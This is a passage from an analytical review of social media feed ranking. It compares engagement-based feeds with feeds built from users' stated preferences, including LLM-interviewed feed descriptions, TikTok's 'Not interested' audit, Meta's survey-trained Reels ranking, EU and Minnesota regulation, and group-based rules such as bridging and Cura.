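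The researchers' conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see goes further than the evidence. X had already chosen all the posts for the user's For You feed, so the correlation measures only their order after that. Shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero, and so could a large number of labelling errors. The figure shows that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, but showing that they improved it would take evidence about people's satisfaction.

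The match here was about what chance would produce, whereas in the news study people's feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random feeds did. The news study used posts' total popularity and a deliberately contrasting set of sources, while this one used X's personalized ranking of ordinary posts. Together, the studies suggest that engagement is often a poor guide to what people say they want, but not that it reliably favors the opposite.

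### An interview before the feed

Written descriptions can express wishes that sliders can't, such as humour in posts about television but not in posts about war. But people often leave out details that turn out to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one participant asked for live scores and sports news and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. Another asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was.

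The researchers used a language model, GPT-5, to interview people about what they wanted. One participant, a sports fan, was asked which leagues to cover and chose American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another was asked where their community was and said northeast Ohio. Both preferred the resulting feeds.

In the main study, 400 Americans each wrote a short description of a feed they would like. Half then had an interview about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The other half wrote a second description with the help of written guidance on the same points. For each description, the model searched up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, removed irrelevant ones and rated the rest from 0 to 1. Participants rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, then said which feed they preferred:

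| How people made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| Interview, in an earlier study | 40% | 22% | 38% |

People also liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds from their first descriptions, and disliked 22% instead of 28%. Written guidance made no clear difference, so the improvement probably came from the interview questions and not just from a second try. But participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

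The study shows that an interview can produce a better feed than a short description. Because both feeds came from people's own descriptions, it can't show whether either is better than a feed ranked by engagement.

The last row of the table comes from an earlier study by the same team. Its 102 participants approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 60% in the feeds from their first descriptions, but they were almost evenly split on which feed they preferred overall. Popowski and colleagues then changed the interview to discourage excessive detail and had people say how important each preference was. These changes may explain the better result in the main study, although some of the difference could be chance.

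### Where the translation failed

People in the main study who did the interview rated their success at the task at 17.1 out of 20 on average before they saw their feeds. They evidently thought they had described what they wanted, but 29% later preferred the feed based on their first, shorter description.

One cause was too much detail. Suppose 200 of 20,000 posts are about gardening. If half of those are friendly, a fifth of the friendly ones contain practical advice, and a fifth of those are about vegetables, only four posts meet every condition. The system needs 20, so it has to fill the other 16 places with posts that fail at least one condition.

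If the ranking gives the conditions similar importance, it may include a friendly, practical post about tax returns. Something like this happened to a participant who wanted posts about Star Wars. The feed based on the first description had plenty, while the interview feed included posts that seemed unrelated to Star Wars. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the extra preferences diluted the main one. They also note that the interviewer didn't know which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for kinds of posts that were rare.

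The system also rated each post separately, so it could not balance the feed as a whole. If a post with a study tip gets the highest rating, 19 more posts with study tips may get high ratings too. Some participants called their interview feeds extremely repetitive and preferred the variety of the other feed. A rule that spreads out similar posts, like the one X uses, might have helped.

Another problem was that people answered questions they didn't much care about. They could mark a preference as mild, ordinary or essential, but those three levels are little help in deciding which preferences to give up when no post satisfies them all.

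Asking people what they want may also change what they want. Interviewed participants rated even the feed based on their first description lower than the other group did, perhaps because the questions had made them more demanding. Many also repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them, so some of these "stated preferences" may have been the language model's ideas that participants thought sounded good.

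### Living with written instructions

Of the four studies, only the test of Bonsai by El Malki and colleagues followed people as they used a feed in everyday life. Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, used the system for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025.

A user describes a feed in ordinary language. A language model suggests where to look for posts and turns the description into a list of things to include or limit, which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits. The user also decides how much to favour relevant, recent or popular posts.

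Participants built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to reduce or remove something. One person asked Bonsai to avoid "outrage-farming content". Another followed researchers who also posted about politics. Muting 30 keywords on Bluesky hadn't removed the political posts, but Bonsai let this person see the research without them. These cases suggest that written instructions can reduce rage bait, though the study didn't measure how much outrage remained.

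Seven annotators compared 420 posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' instructions. They judged 70% to be relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% to be posts that the user had asked not to see. The researchers didn't test any other feed this way, so it isn't clear how much better these feeds are than what Bluesky already offered.

Engagement can still influence a Bonsai feed. The system measures popularity by giving a post one point for each like, two for each reply and three for each repost. Someone who asks for posts about trains and chooses the "Trending" setting could see a provocative post about train passengers near the top, unless the instructions exclude it.

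### The effort of asking for what you want

Bonsai's users differed in how much work they were willing to do. Four kept improving their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. Five made few changes because the first version was good enough. The first feed disappointed the other six, who either stopped using it or built a different one. One of them had asked for local accounts, but Bonsai had no information about where accounts were based. It suggested other posts without making clear that it couldn't meet the request.

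Some wishes were hard to put into words. One person found it difficult to describe their sense of humour. Another knew what they disliked when they saw it but couldn't define it, and suggested that people might give examples of posts instead.

Other wishes were easy to put into words, but participants were uncomfortable writing them down. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when other people had to live through it. Another worried about deliberately writing rules for an echo chamber, even though they believed their ordinary feeds already created one. One advantage of inferring people's wishes from behaviour is that they can scroll past a post without having to justify it to themselves.

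What people want also changes. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues pointed out that people might feel liberal on some days and not on others. A description of what a user wants may go out of date, and the user might not remember what it said. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that platforms keep a list of each user's instructions, with buttons to strengthen or weaken each one. Somebody who asked for more posts about a local election could weaken that instruction after the vote.

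Several Bonsai users wanted to make corrections while they scrolled, without visiting a separate website. *Compass* (2026) describes a similar system, meant to realign feeds continuously through users' reflections during use. But even a quick correction takes more effort than scrolling. One Bonsai user wanted more control and to "continue to be lazy", and suggested a feed that combined instructions with behaviour.

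### Whether people would keep using these feeds

A feed based on stated wishes might reflect the person someone would like to be. If so, they may admire it and stop opening it. None of the four studies lasted long enough to find out:

| Study | People | Time | Feed used for comparison | Did it ask which feed people preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | One survey and an hour's interview | Posts in order of total engagement | Yes, for a fictional user |
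| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | 141 and 250 | One session | X's For You feed | No |
| Popowski and colleagues | 400 | About 40 minutes | A feed from the person's first description | Yes |
| El Malki and colleagues | 15 | Median of 11 days | None | Only informally, in interviews |

Most participants in the news study were more satisfied with the feeds they had built than with the engagement feed. This is the only direct comparison of the two in these studies, and its 20 participants were judging what would suit somebody else.

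Bonsai has the only evidence about repeated use. The median participant loaded their feeds 68 times a week, which suggests real interest. But participants had volunteered for a study of custom feeds and received a $50 gift card for completing both interviews. One went back to Bluesky's Following feed after noticing that the posts they engaged with most in their Bonsai feed came from accounts they already followed.

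A better test would randomly give people either a feed based on their stated wishes or their usual engagement-ranked feed, let them switch whenever they liked, and follow them for at least several months.

### Whether the posts were true

None of the studies had anyone check whether the posts in the finished feeds were accurate. Kim and colleagues came closest, using ratings of news sources to show that participants put more trustworthy sources near the top than the engagement feed did. Eleven of the 20 participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as something an ideal feed should have. But a source's rating doesn't show whether a particular post is true, and ratings of news outlets are little help in judging a video from an unknown health enthusiast.

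None of the 19 sliders is for truth. The video claiming that herbal tea can replace blood pressure tablets might score highly for caring, since it encourages viewers to look after their parents. A user who asked for more caring posts could then see it more often.

People can ask for accuracy in written instructions. One participant in the study by Popowski and colleagues asked for unbiased, reliable news, and the interview turned this into instructions to give misinformation a rating of 0 and to favour calm posts with links to reputable sources. But the model rated posts without checking their claims against other evidence, so a false post with a calm tone and a respectable-looking link could still get a high rating. Participants then rated how much they liked each post, but not whether it was true.

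## User controls and survey signals in working products

Large platforms already ask ordinary users what they want through "Not interested" buttons, topic sliders and, more recently, boxes for written requests. Some also run surveys inside the feed. Unlike most of the experiments so far, these tools also cover short video. But a control changes little if the ranking barely responds to it or hardly anyone uses it.

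### Telling TikTok to stop

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether people can remove a subject from their TikTok feed once the app has adapted to their interest in it. They ran artificial accounts on simulated Android phones because most people use TikTok on a phone and earlier audits had mainly studied the website.

Two accounts with different histories will get different feeds whatever buttons they press, so the researchers copied an account. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok as one account watched and skipped videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. Four clones made this way received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history. Any later difference between clones should come from what each one did next or from some randomness in TikTok's feed.

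The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each run had three phases, and every account saw 200 videos from the For You feed in each phase:

1. One account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then opened the For You feed, watched every video on the topic and skipped the rest within two seconds.
2. The researchers made four clones of that account. Two skipped everything. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
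3. One account from each pair carried on as before. The other went back to watching videos on the topic.

TikTok quickly adjusted to each account's interest. In the first phase, accounts interested in cooking or sports betting saw 89 videos on their topic out of 200, and those interested in fitness saw 76. Accounts that skipped every video from the start saw 17 about cooking and three each about fitness and betting.

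Before the main runs, the researchers compared the signals on cooking alone, using two clones for each behaviour:

| What the accounts did | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

"Not interested" cut cooking videos by 84% compared with watching them, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. Skipping cut them by about half. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen main runs and about equally well in the other five.

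The button therefore works, at least for these topics. It had an effect even though the accounts in the main runs watched each video first, which TikTok would normally treat as a sign that they liked it. But people may not know the button exists, since TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video.

### When the topic comes back

The third phase tested whether the effect lasts. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account that resumed watching saw significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which was still skipping or pressing the button:

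| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These counts may miss smaller relapses because the test was strict. If the twin saw ten videos on the topic, the other account had to see about 25 for the difference to count. Accounts that had pressed the button also had fewer chances to relapse. At the rates in the cooking test, they would see about ten cooking videos in 200, compared with 32 for accounts that had only skipped. Seeing fewer videos on a topic is itself a benefit to someone trying to avoid it.

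In the third phase, the accounts stopped pressing the button and watched every video on the topic that TikTok offered. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the topic would return for someone who stopped pressing it but kept scrolling past those videos.

It is also debatable whether TikTok did anything wrong. A man who got bored of cooking videos in March and starts watching them again in May probably wants more, but a man who is trying to give up gambling and watches a betting video at midnight probably doesn't. Both send TikTok the same signal. In the two-selves model, the tap on "Not interested" comes from the reflective self and the midnight viewing from the impulsive one, and in a third of the runs the viewing overrode the tap. A setting that stays on until the user removes it would protect the second man but slightly inconvenience the first.

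Real users may get different results, because the accounts in this audit never liked, shared or followed anything and had no new interest to replace the old one. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, a new interest in cooking pushed videos about vaccines and climate change out of the feed without any use of the button, so people who find something else to watch may lose an unwanted topic sooner. US politics didn't fade in that audit, so it is the obvious subject for a repeat of this one.

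Some users report that such buttons don't work at all. In 2023, the Panoptykon Foundation documented a case in which Facebook kept showing distressing medical posts to a user with health anxiety who had asked more than 100 times to see fewer of them, according to *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* in the newsletter techandsocialcohesion. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a statistically significant drop can still be smaller than a person expects. Someone who asks never to see betting again won't be satisfied with a feed that has half as much of it. Some controls are also designed to wear off. When Facebook added a "Show Less" option for Reels, it said that the option would temporarily lower a video's ranking score, according to Social Media Today.

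### How a few answers can rank everyone's feed

A survey can affect the feeds of people who never use a control. The platform asks a small number of users about particular videos, trains a model to predict how any user would answer about any video, and adds that prediction to the ranking score.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes how the company surveys people about the short videos it recommends. Each day Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewer to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video just shown matches their interests. Meta turns each rating into a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it.

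The model's main inputs are the ranking system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. In effect, people's survey answers help decide how much each predicted reaction should count. At X, staff decide this by choosing weights. If people often share videos that they later say don't match their interests, the model can learn to give shares less weight. It can't distinguish between videos with identical inputs.

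Meta's test figures suggest that the company had been poor at judging interest. Its earlier rule of thumb was right about 59.5% of the time, and the new model was right 71.5% of the time. The published figures imply that people's answers counted as a match for about 39% of the videos, so a rule that always guessed "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time and beaten the old one. For 1,000 videos, the figures work out roughly like this:

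| | Old rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos marked as a match | 367 | 408 |
| Viewers agreed | 177 | 258 |
| Viewers disagreed | 190 | 150 |
| Real matches missed | 213 | 132 |

The survey-trained model was clearly better, but viewers still disagreed with more than a third of the matches it picked. Videos with high predicted interest get what Meta calls a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down. Meta also uses the model at an earlier stage to decide which videos to consider.

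### A formula for boosting and demoting

*Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, gives more detail about a similar system on an unnamed video feed. The survey asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. It appeared after randomly chosen videos, including skipped ones, so the answers didn't come only from viewers who liked what they saw.

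A model estimates p, the chance that a given person would answer "likely" or "very likely" rather than "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The ranking then changes a video's score as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p).
- If p is in between, the score stays the same.

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.5. These values are invented, as are the videos:

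| Video | Original score | p | Change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man insults train passengers | 0.65 | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.51 |
| A recipe for soup | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| How to mend a chair | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.65 |

The adjustment reverses the order. If the insult had started at 0.90, it would have dropped only to 0.76 and stayed on top. The effect of a survey therefore depends heavily on α and β, which the company chooses.

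Bakhshi and colleagues set the cut-offs so that the model would be correct for 80% of the videos it boosted and 60% of those it demoted. People would therefore have said they would come back for up to two in five of the demoted videos. That error rate may be tolerable for a small adjustment, but it would be a serious problem if a platform used the same model to remove videos.

### Results that Meta reports about itself

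Both tests compared users whose ranking included the survey prediction with users whose ranking didn't. Meta says its Reels test, on more than 10 million users, increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ones by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. Violations of its content rules fell by 0.34%.

The effects that Bakhshi and colleagues found in a 14-day test were mostly much smaller:

| Measure | Change |
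|---|---|
| Visits per user | +0.030% |
| Rate of likes | +0.169% |
| Rate of skips | −0.188% |
| Reported content | −1.36% |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% |

The paper's text gives these changes in percentage points, but visits per user is a count, so they are presumably percentages. A rise of 0.030% is one extra visit in about 3,300. All the changes in the table are statistically significant, which mainly shows that the test was large.

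The 5.2% rise in engagement in the Reels test is hard to explain because Meta's post doesn't say how long the test lasted or what counted as engagement. Companies also tend to publish their successes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns of a "winner's curse", in which the best result from a large batch of experiments owes part of its size to luck. The Reels survey ratings have a further weakness, because Meta measured success with the same kind of question it used to train the model. Asking people whether their whole session had been worthwhile would have been a better check.

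Even with these doubts, the results suggest that a platform can listen to users without losing business. Neither test found a loss of engagement, and both found fewer signs of unwanted content. This fits the experience of the workshop participants who said that adding quality to the ranking can raise retention. But neither test measured anger, and a drop in reported content is weak evidence of a drop in false videos that viewers believe.

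Pinterest also surveys its users on questions such as whether a picture is inspiring. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says Pinterest uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch, and techandsocialcohesion adds that Pinterest trains its recommendations on them. Neither source reports results. According to the institute, most platforms that run surveys don't use them to rank feeds directly, because answers are inconsistent and frequent questions annoy people.

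### Who chooses the question

Bakhshi and colleagues compared their question about returning with two others. One asked how well a video matched the person's interests, and the other asked whether it had been worth their time. They then tried to predict who would come back the next day:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other data | 78.0% |
| The same, plus the answer on returning | 83.0% |
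| The same, plus the answer on interests | 78.2% |
| The same, plus the answer on time well spent | 78.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, which is unsurprising, since people who say they will come back do so more often. This gives a company a commercial reason to prefer that question to the one about time well spent, even though the latter is closer to what a critic of engagement-based ranking would want to know.

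People's average answers about returning and about time well spent had a correlation of 0.63 within the same type of content. But someone following a feud between two presenters might expect to come back for more and still think it a waste of time. A question about interests has a similar problem with rage bait, because someone who cares about politics could truthfully answer that an infuriating political clip matches their interests.

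None of the three questions is about accuracy, so a viewer who believed the herbal tea video could give it the highest rating on all of them.

### What people can ask for now

In 2026 several platforms began letting people state wishes in their own words, much as participants did in the studies of written instructions. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*, a republished TechCrunch article, describes the main tools:

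| Platform | Tool | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | "Dear Algo" (February 2026) | The user publishes a post asking for more or less of something |
| Threads | "Your Algo" (June 2026) | The user asks privately, and the request lasts one, three or seven days |
| Instagram | "Your Algorithm" (Reels in December 2025, other feeds in June 2026) | The user sees the topics Instagram has inferred and asks for more or less of each |
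| TikTok | "Manage Topics" (2024) | The user moves a slider for topics such as sport or current affairs |
| TikTok | Smart keyword filters (2025) | The user blocks a word, and TikTok also limits similar words |

YouTube has also tested a box where users can type requests, and Musk promised that X users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, according to techandsocialcohesion.

Making requests private was probably an improvement. Some Bonsai users were uncomfortable even writing certain wishes down, and using "Dear Algo" would have meant announcing those wishes to their followers. The time limit on "Your Algo" also has advantages, because wishes go out of date. But a person who always wants less stressful news would have to repeat the request at least once a week, while Threads keeps learning from their behaviour without any effort from them.

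Topic sliders are an imprecise way to reduce rage bait, because rage bait is a style of talking about a subject. Someone who turns down current affairs on TikTok will presumably see fewer angry rants, but also fewer calm explanations of the budget. Turning up a health topic could bring more videos from doctors and more from sellers of miracle cures. Written requests can be more precise, if the system can recognize what they describe. None of these companies has published a test showing how closely the resulting feeds match people's requests.

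Bluesky's custom feeds let people replace the ranking entirely. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes several tools for building them, including SkyFeed, which offers six ways of ordering posts, and Graze, which has a marketplace for feeds. A feed built by one person can serve thousands of others, so most users only need to choose one.

Users of a custom feed have to trust whoever built it. Graze lets feed builders sell sponsored posts, which can give them the same incentive to hold users' attention that a large platform has. But leaving a feed is easier than leaving a platform, because a user who gets tired of the advertisements can drop the feed without losing their account or the people they follow.

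### How many people use the controls

Platforms have published very little about how much people use feed controls. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls existing controls "limited and underutilized" but gives no usage figures. techandsocialcohesion cites research in which people who could type requests to a feed reported more satisfaction and a greater sense of control. This shows that people like such a tool when a researcher gives it to them, but not how many would look for it in a settings menu.

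The best figure comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, where 24% of participants were using the newest-first feed before the study began. This may be higher than for most controls, because X put the choice at the top of the screen and the participants had agreed to take part in research about social media. Still, it suggests that a substantial minority will change their feed if doing so takes one tap.

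Whether people use a control also depends on when the platform offers it. The institute recommends asking people when they sign up or after a major change to the product, instead of leaving the option deep in the settings.

### The European right to a feed without profiling

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes.

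A feed without profiling may still contain provocative or inaccurate videos. It could show the newest posts from followed accounts, or it could show everyone in a country the same popular videos, ranked by total engagement. If the most popular videos are provocative, a user who exercises the right to a feed without profiling could see more of them.

Companies can also make an option so awkward that few people use it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this in 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta on 2 October to make the option without profiling directly accessible for the home page, Reels and comments on Facebook and Instagram. The court also ordered Meta to stop the apps from switching people back to the profiled feed when they moved around the app or reopened it.

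A feed setting that keeps resetting loses users quickly. Suppose 1,000 people choose the newest-first feed, and each time the app resets their choice, a tenth of those still using it don't choose it again. After ten resets, only about 350 are left. A company looking at that number might conclude that people prefer the ranked feed, even though the resets caused the drop.

Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). In February, Bits of Freedom (2026) said that most Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands could choose between the two timelines. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March, Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reported. The court also raised the maximum penalty for disobeying it from €5 million to €10 million, according to MLex's *Meta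 faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026). The new maximum is still small for a company that could agree to a $17 billion settlement in the United States.

The ruling came in preliminary proceedings and applies only to the Netherlands. It protects people who choose a different feed, while everyone else keeps the ranked one. If Meta published how many users in the Netherlands and neighbouring Belgium now choose the newest-first feed, researchers could compare the two and see how much the menu design had discouraged people from choosing it.

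### What Minnesota's law requires

Minnesota has a law about the preferences people express on social media, but accounts of it differ. According to techandsocialcohesion, it would make platforms provide accessible controls and limit ranking that ignores them. That description matches a draft the Minnesota House of Representatives (2024) considered, which would have let users mark content as high or low quality and required platforms to rank it accordingly.

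As enacted, the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency requirements for social media platforms* (2025) is a disclosure rule that requires a platform to explain how it assesses content quality and users' expressed preferences, and how much weight each has in the ranking compared with other signals. Comments and reshares don't count as expressed preferences under the law (Minnesota Legislature, 2024), so a platform can't describe an angry reply as a request for more content like it.

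Platforms must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its effect on how much users view content they have called low-quality or contrary to their preferences. These disclosures would provide much of the missing evidence. Meta would have to disclose how much weight it gives its interest survey relative to watch time, and publish its failed experiments as well as its successful ones.

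NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block the law on 30 June 2025. NetChoice (2025) argues that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech and would force companies to reveal trade secrets. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, replied that companies had been testing addictive algorithms on Minnesotans "effectively in secret", as the Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'* reported. The trade-secret argument has some force, because publishing weights also helps people game them. But X has published its weights since August and still changes them often.

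The judge had not ruled by 29 April 2026, according to MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota's social media health warning law* (2026). NetChoice has also challenged a separate Minnesota law on warning labels. That law took effect on 1 July, but the attorney general agreed not to enforce it immediately (MPR News, 2026). One of the state's labels advises people to use tools such as "not interested".

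### Defaults and optional controls

A control helps only the people who use it, so a small change to the default ranking can remove more unwanted videos overall. For example, 1,000 people who each see 20 unwanted betting videos a week see 20,000 in total. If 50 of them press "Not interested" and this removes 84% of the betting videos from their feeds, as in the cooking test, the total falls by 4.2%, to 19,160. If the platform instead changes its default ranking so that everyone sees 10% fewer, the total falls to 18,000.

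The control is much better, though, for the 50 people who pressed the button. They see about three betting videos a week, compared with 18 under the new default. The case for the default is strongest if the people most harmed by betting videos are the least likely to press a button, which seems plausible for compulsive gamblers.

The main argument against relying on defaults is that the company chooses the survey question and its weight, and users may never learn either. A newest-first default is easier to understand, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that such feeds can expose people to more harmful content and that some users switch back to a ranked feed.

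A platform can combine the two by training everyone's ranking on surveys and giving a lasting control to anyone who disagrees with it. The institute's proposed model law, as quoted by techandsocialcohesion, takes roughly this approach. It would require platforms to let people state their preferences, take reasonable steps to make the feed follow them, and set a default aimed at long-term value to users. HF3980, a Minnesota bill summarized by track.mn, would impose similar duties. It would also bar platforms from degrading the service of people who use the controls, and require long-running comparison groups to check the effects.

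Some legislators have chosen a default for children that users can't change. From 1 July 2027, Minnesota's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, signed in May 2026, will ban the accounts of children aged 15 and under from showing feeds based on personal information. Children will still be able to see posts from accounts they follow. The law also bans autoplay and infinite scrolling on their accounts, so it would remove most of a feed like TikTok's.

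Free-speech challenges could affect how far such laws can go. A federal appeals court refused to block California's rule on "addictive feeds" for minors, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*. EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the decision, says the court left open whether ranking based on users' behaviour counts as a company's speech.

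If Minnesota's ban takes effect, researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, who can keep their ranked feeds. Because the ban would remove autoplay, infinite scrolling and many notifications at the same time as ranked feeds, researchers could learn whether the combined change helps, but not how much of any benefit came from removing the ranking.

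## Designs that rank for groups, and their trade-offs

People rarely use controls or fill in surveys, so a platform that wants to rank by what people say they want has few answers to work with. Pooling a group's answers lets the platform use them for every member. If a thousand gardeners each rate one gardening post a week, the platform gets a thousand ratings a week, which it can use to rank the feed of a gardener who has never rated anything.

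Pooling creates new problems, since members of a group disagree with each other and someone has to decide who belongs. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), later renamed *Community by Design*, makes the most ambitious proposal for dealing with these problems. Glen Weyl works at Microsoft Research, and his co-author Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. The proposal builds on simpler rules for combining people's opinions, and a small example shows how much the choice of rule matters.

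### A hundred people and three posts

Imagine a town forum with 100 members. Group A has 60 people, who want a new bypass, and group B has 40, who don't. The forum asks everyone whether they would like more posts like these three:

- The rage bait says that anyone who cycles to work is a freeloader.
- A's favourite argues for the bypass.
- The shared-interest post gives the swimming pool's new opening hours.

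All the figures are invented:

| Post | Predicted reactions | Approval in A | Approval in B | Pooled approval | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rage bait | 40 | 30% | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| A's favourite | 25 | 90% | 20% | 62% | 20% |
| Shared-interest post | 15 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Pooled approval counts every member equally. For A's favourite, it is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. The forum could use any of these columns to rank its feed:

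| Ranking rule | Post in first place |
|---|---|
| Engagement | Rage bait |
| Pooled approval | A's favourite |
| A separate feed for A | A's favourite |
| A separate feed for B | Shared-interest post |
| Lower of the two approvals | Shared-interest post |

In this example, every rule that uses approval ranks the rage bait last, so asking people what they want is enough to demote it. The choice of rule only affects which of the other two posts ranks first.

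But the rage bait does badly partly because even A doesn't much like it. Suppose it insulted opponents of the bypass instead, and 90% of A enjoyed it. It would tie for first place in A's feed, and its pooled approval would rise to 58%, just behind the other two posts. Only B's feed and the lower-of-two rule would still rank it low. Ranking by stated preference had the same weakness in the study by Milli and colleagues, where attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Rules that require approval from both sides are most useful against rage bait that one side enjoys.

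### Approval from both sides

The lower-of-two rule is a simple form of bridging-based ranking. Weyl and colleagues draw on work on bridging by Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who is a co-author of theirs. Bridging aims to help people on different sides understand and trust each other more, not to make them agree. Approval from both sides is only a rough sign that a post does this, because a post about the pool's opening hours might please everyone without changing what anybody thinks of the other side.

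A platform can look for users who have disagreed in the past and favour posts that both are likely to approve of, without asking anyone to declare a side. *Community Notes* (2025) explains this approach in a study of the system that lets X users add context to posts.

Weyl and colleagues review several ways that earlier systems have combined approval. YourView, an Australian policy forum, gave people more credibility if those who disagreed with them rated their arguments highly. Polis, an online consultation tool that Taiwan has used for public debates, multiplies together the levels of support in each group. In the town forum, this would give the shared-interest post a score of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, A's favourite 0.18 and the rage bait 0.03.

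Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, draws on an older idea from voting theory, in which a group's weight grows with the square root of its size. The reasoning is that members of a group tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra member adds less information. Under this rule, group A would have about 55% of the weight instead of 60%, which would lower A's favourite to 58.5% and put the shared-interest post first for everyone.

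There is little direct evidence on how such a rule affects a whole feed. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the ranker closest to this rule used a language model's estimates of approval instead of people's actual approval.

### Letting a few members set the taste

Some communities want a particular character more than they want a compromise. A forum about technology regulation, for example, might want to keep out cryptocurrency promotions, however many people vote for them. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed for such communities on Reddit, a site made up of forums on particular subjects.

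An administrator picks curators, the members whose taste the feed should follow. Everyone votes on posts as usual, and a model learns whose votes tend to match each curator's. If a curator usually likes what Priya likes and dislikes what Tom likes, an upvote from Priya raises the estimated chance that the curator would approve, while an upvote from Tom lowers it. The model also uses the post's text, its author and any website it links to.

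If at least half of the curators have voted for a post or probably would, everyone sees it. Other posts stay "backstage", where members can still find them and vote. Each new vote updates the estimate of how many curators would support the post, so it can move backstage or out again.

With a threshold of 50%, the town forum's feed would depend on who the curators were. If they were all from A, the feed would show A's favourite and the pool's opening hours. If they were all from B, it would show only the opening hours. If every member were a curator, it would show both posts. The rage bait would stay backstage in all three cases.

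### How well Cura works

He and colleagues tested the model on nearly two million votes that Reddit users had chosen to make public. On a test with equal numbers of votes for and against, it predicted 82% correctly, compared with 66% for a model that predicted each post's majority vote.

That test included posts the model might have seen during training, along with other people's votes on them. In a separate test on unfamiliar posts, the model was right 73% of the time before any votes came in, 82% after ten votes and 92% after twenty. The last figure applies only to posts that get twenty votes, and the median post in the first test had one.

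They also tested whether different curators produced noticeably different feeds. Twenty people each looked at 15 pairs of feeds and guessed which one a particular group had curated. They were right 85% of the time. Everyone could tell a world news feed curated by India forum members from one curated by France forum members, partly because the first often mentioned India. This shows that curators change a feed, but not that members prefer the result.

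The evidence most relevant to rage bait comes from Reddit's forum for teenagers. Software and paid reviewers checked 1,500 posts for slurs, bigotry, personal attacks, inflammatory political claims and similar violations:

| Curators | Posts with a violation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 4.5–6.9% |
| All members with at least five votes | 3.5% | 2.4–5.0% |
| Members who were also active in a lesbian forum | 2.5% | 1.4–4.1% |

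The paper's claim that curation halves antisocial content fits the last row, which comes from one of four small groups that the researchers tried as curators. When all reasonably active members were curators, antisocial content fell by 37%, and the confidence interval overlaps the one for no curation. The width of the no-curation interval suggests that it covers all 1,500 posts, so some of the improvement may come from showing fewer posts. A better comparison would keep the same number of posts with the highest ordinary Reddit scores.

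Curating by all members also gives the most frequent voters less control over what everyone else sees than ordinary voting does. In this data, the most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes, but Cura can estimate how quieter members would have voted.

### Community by Design

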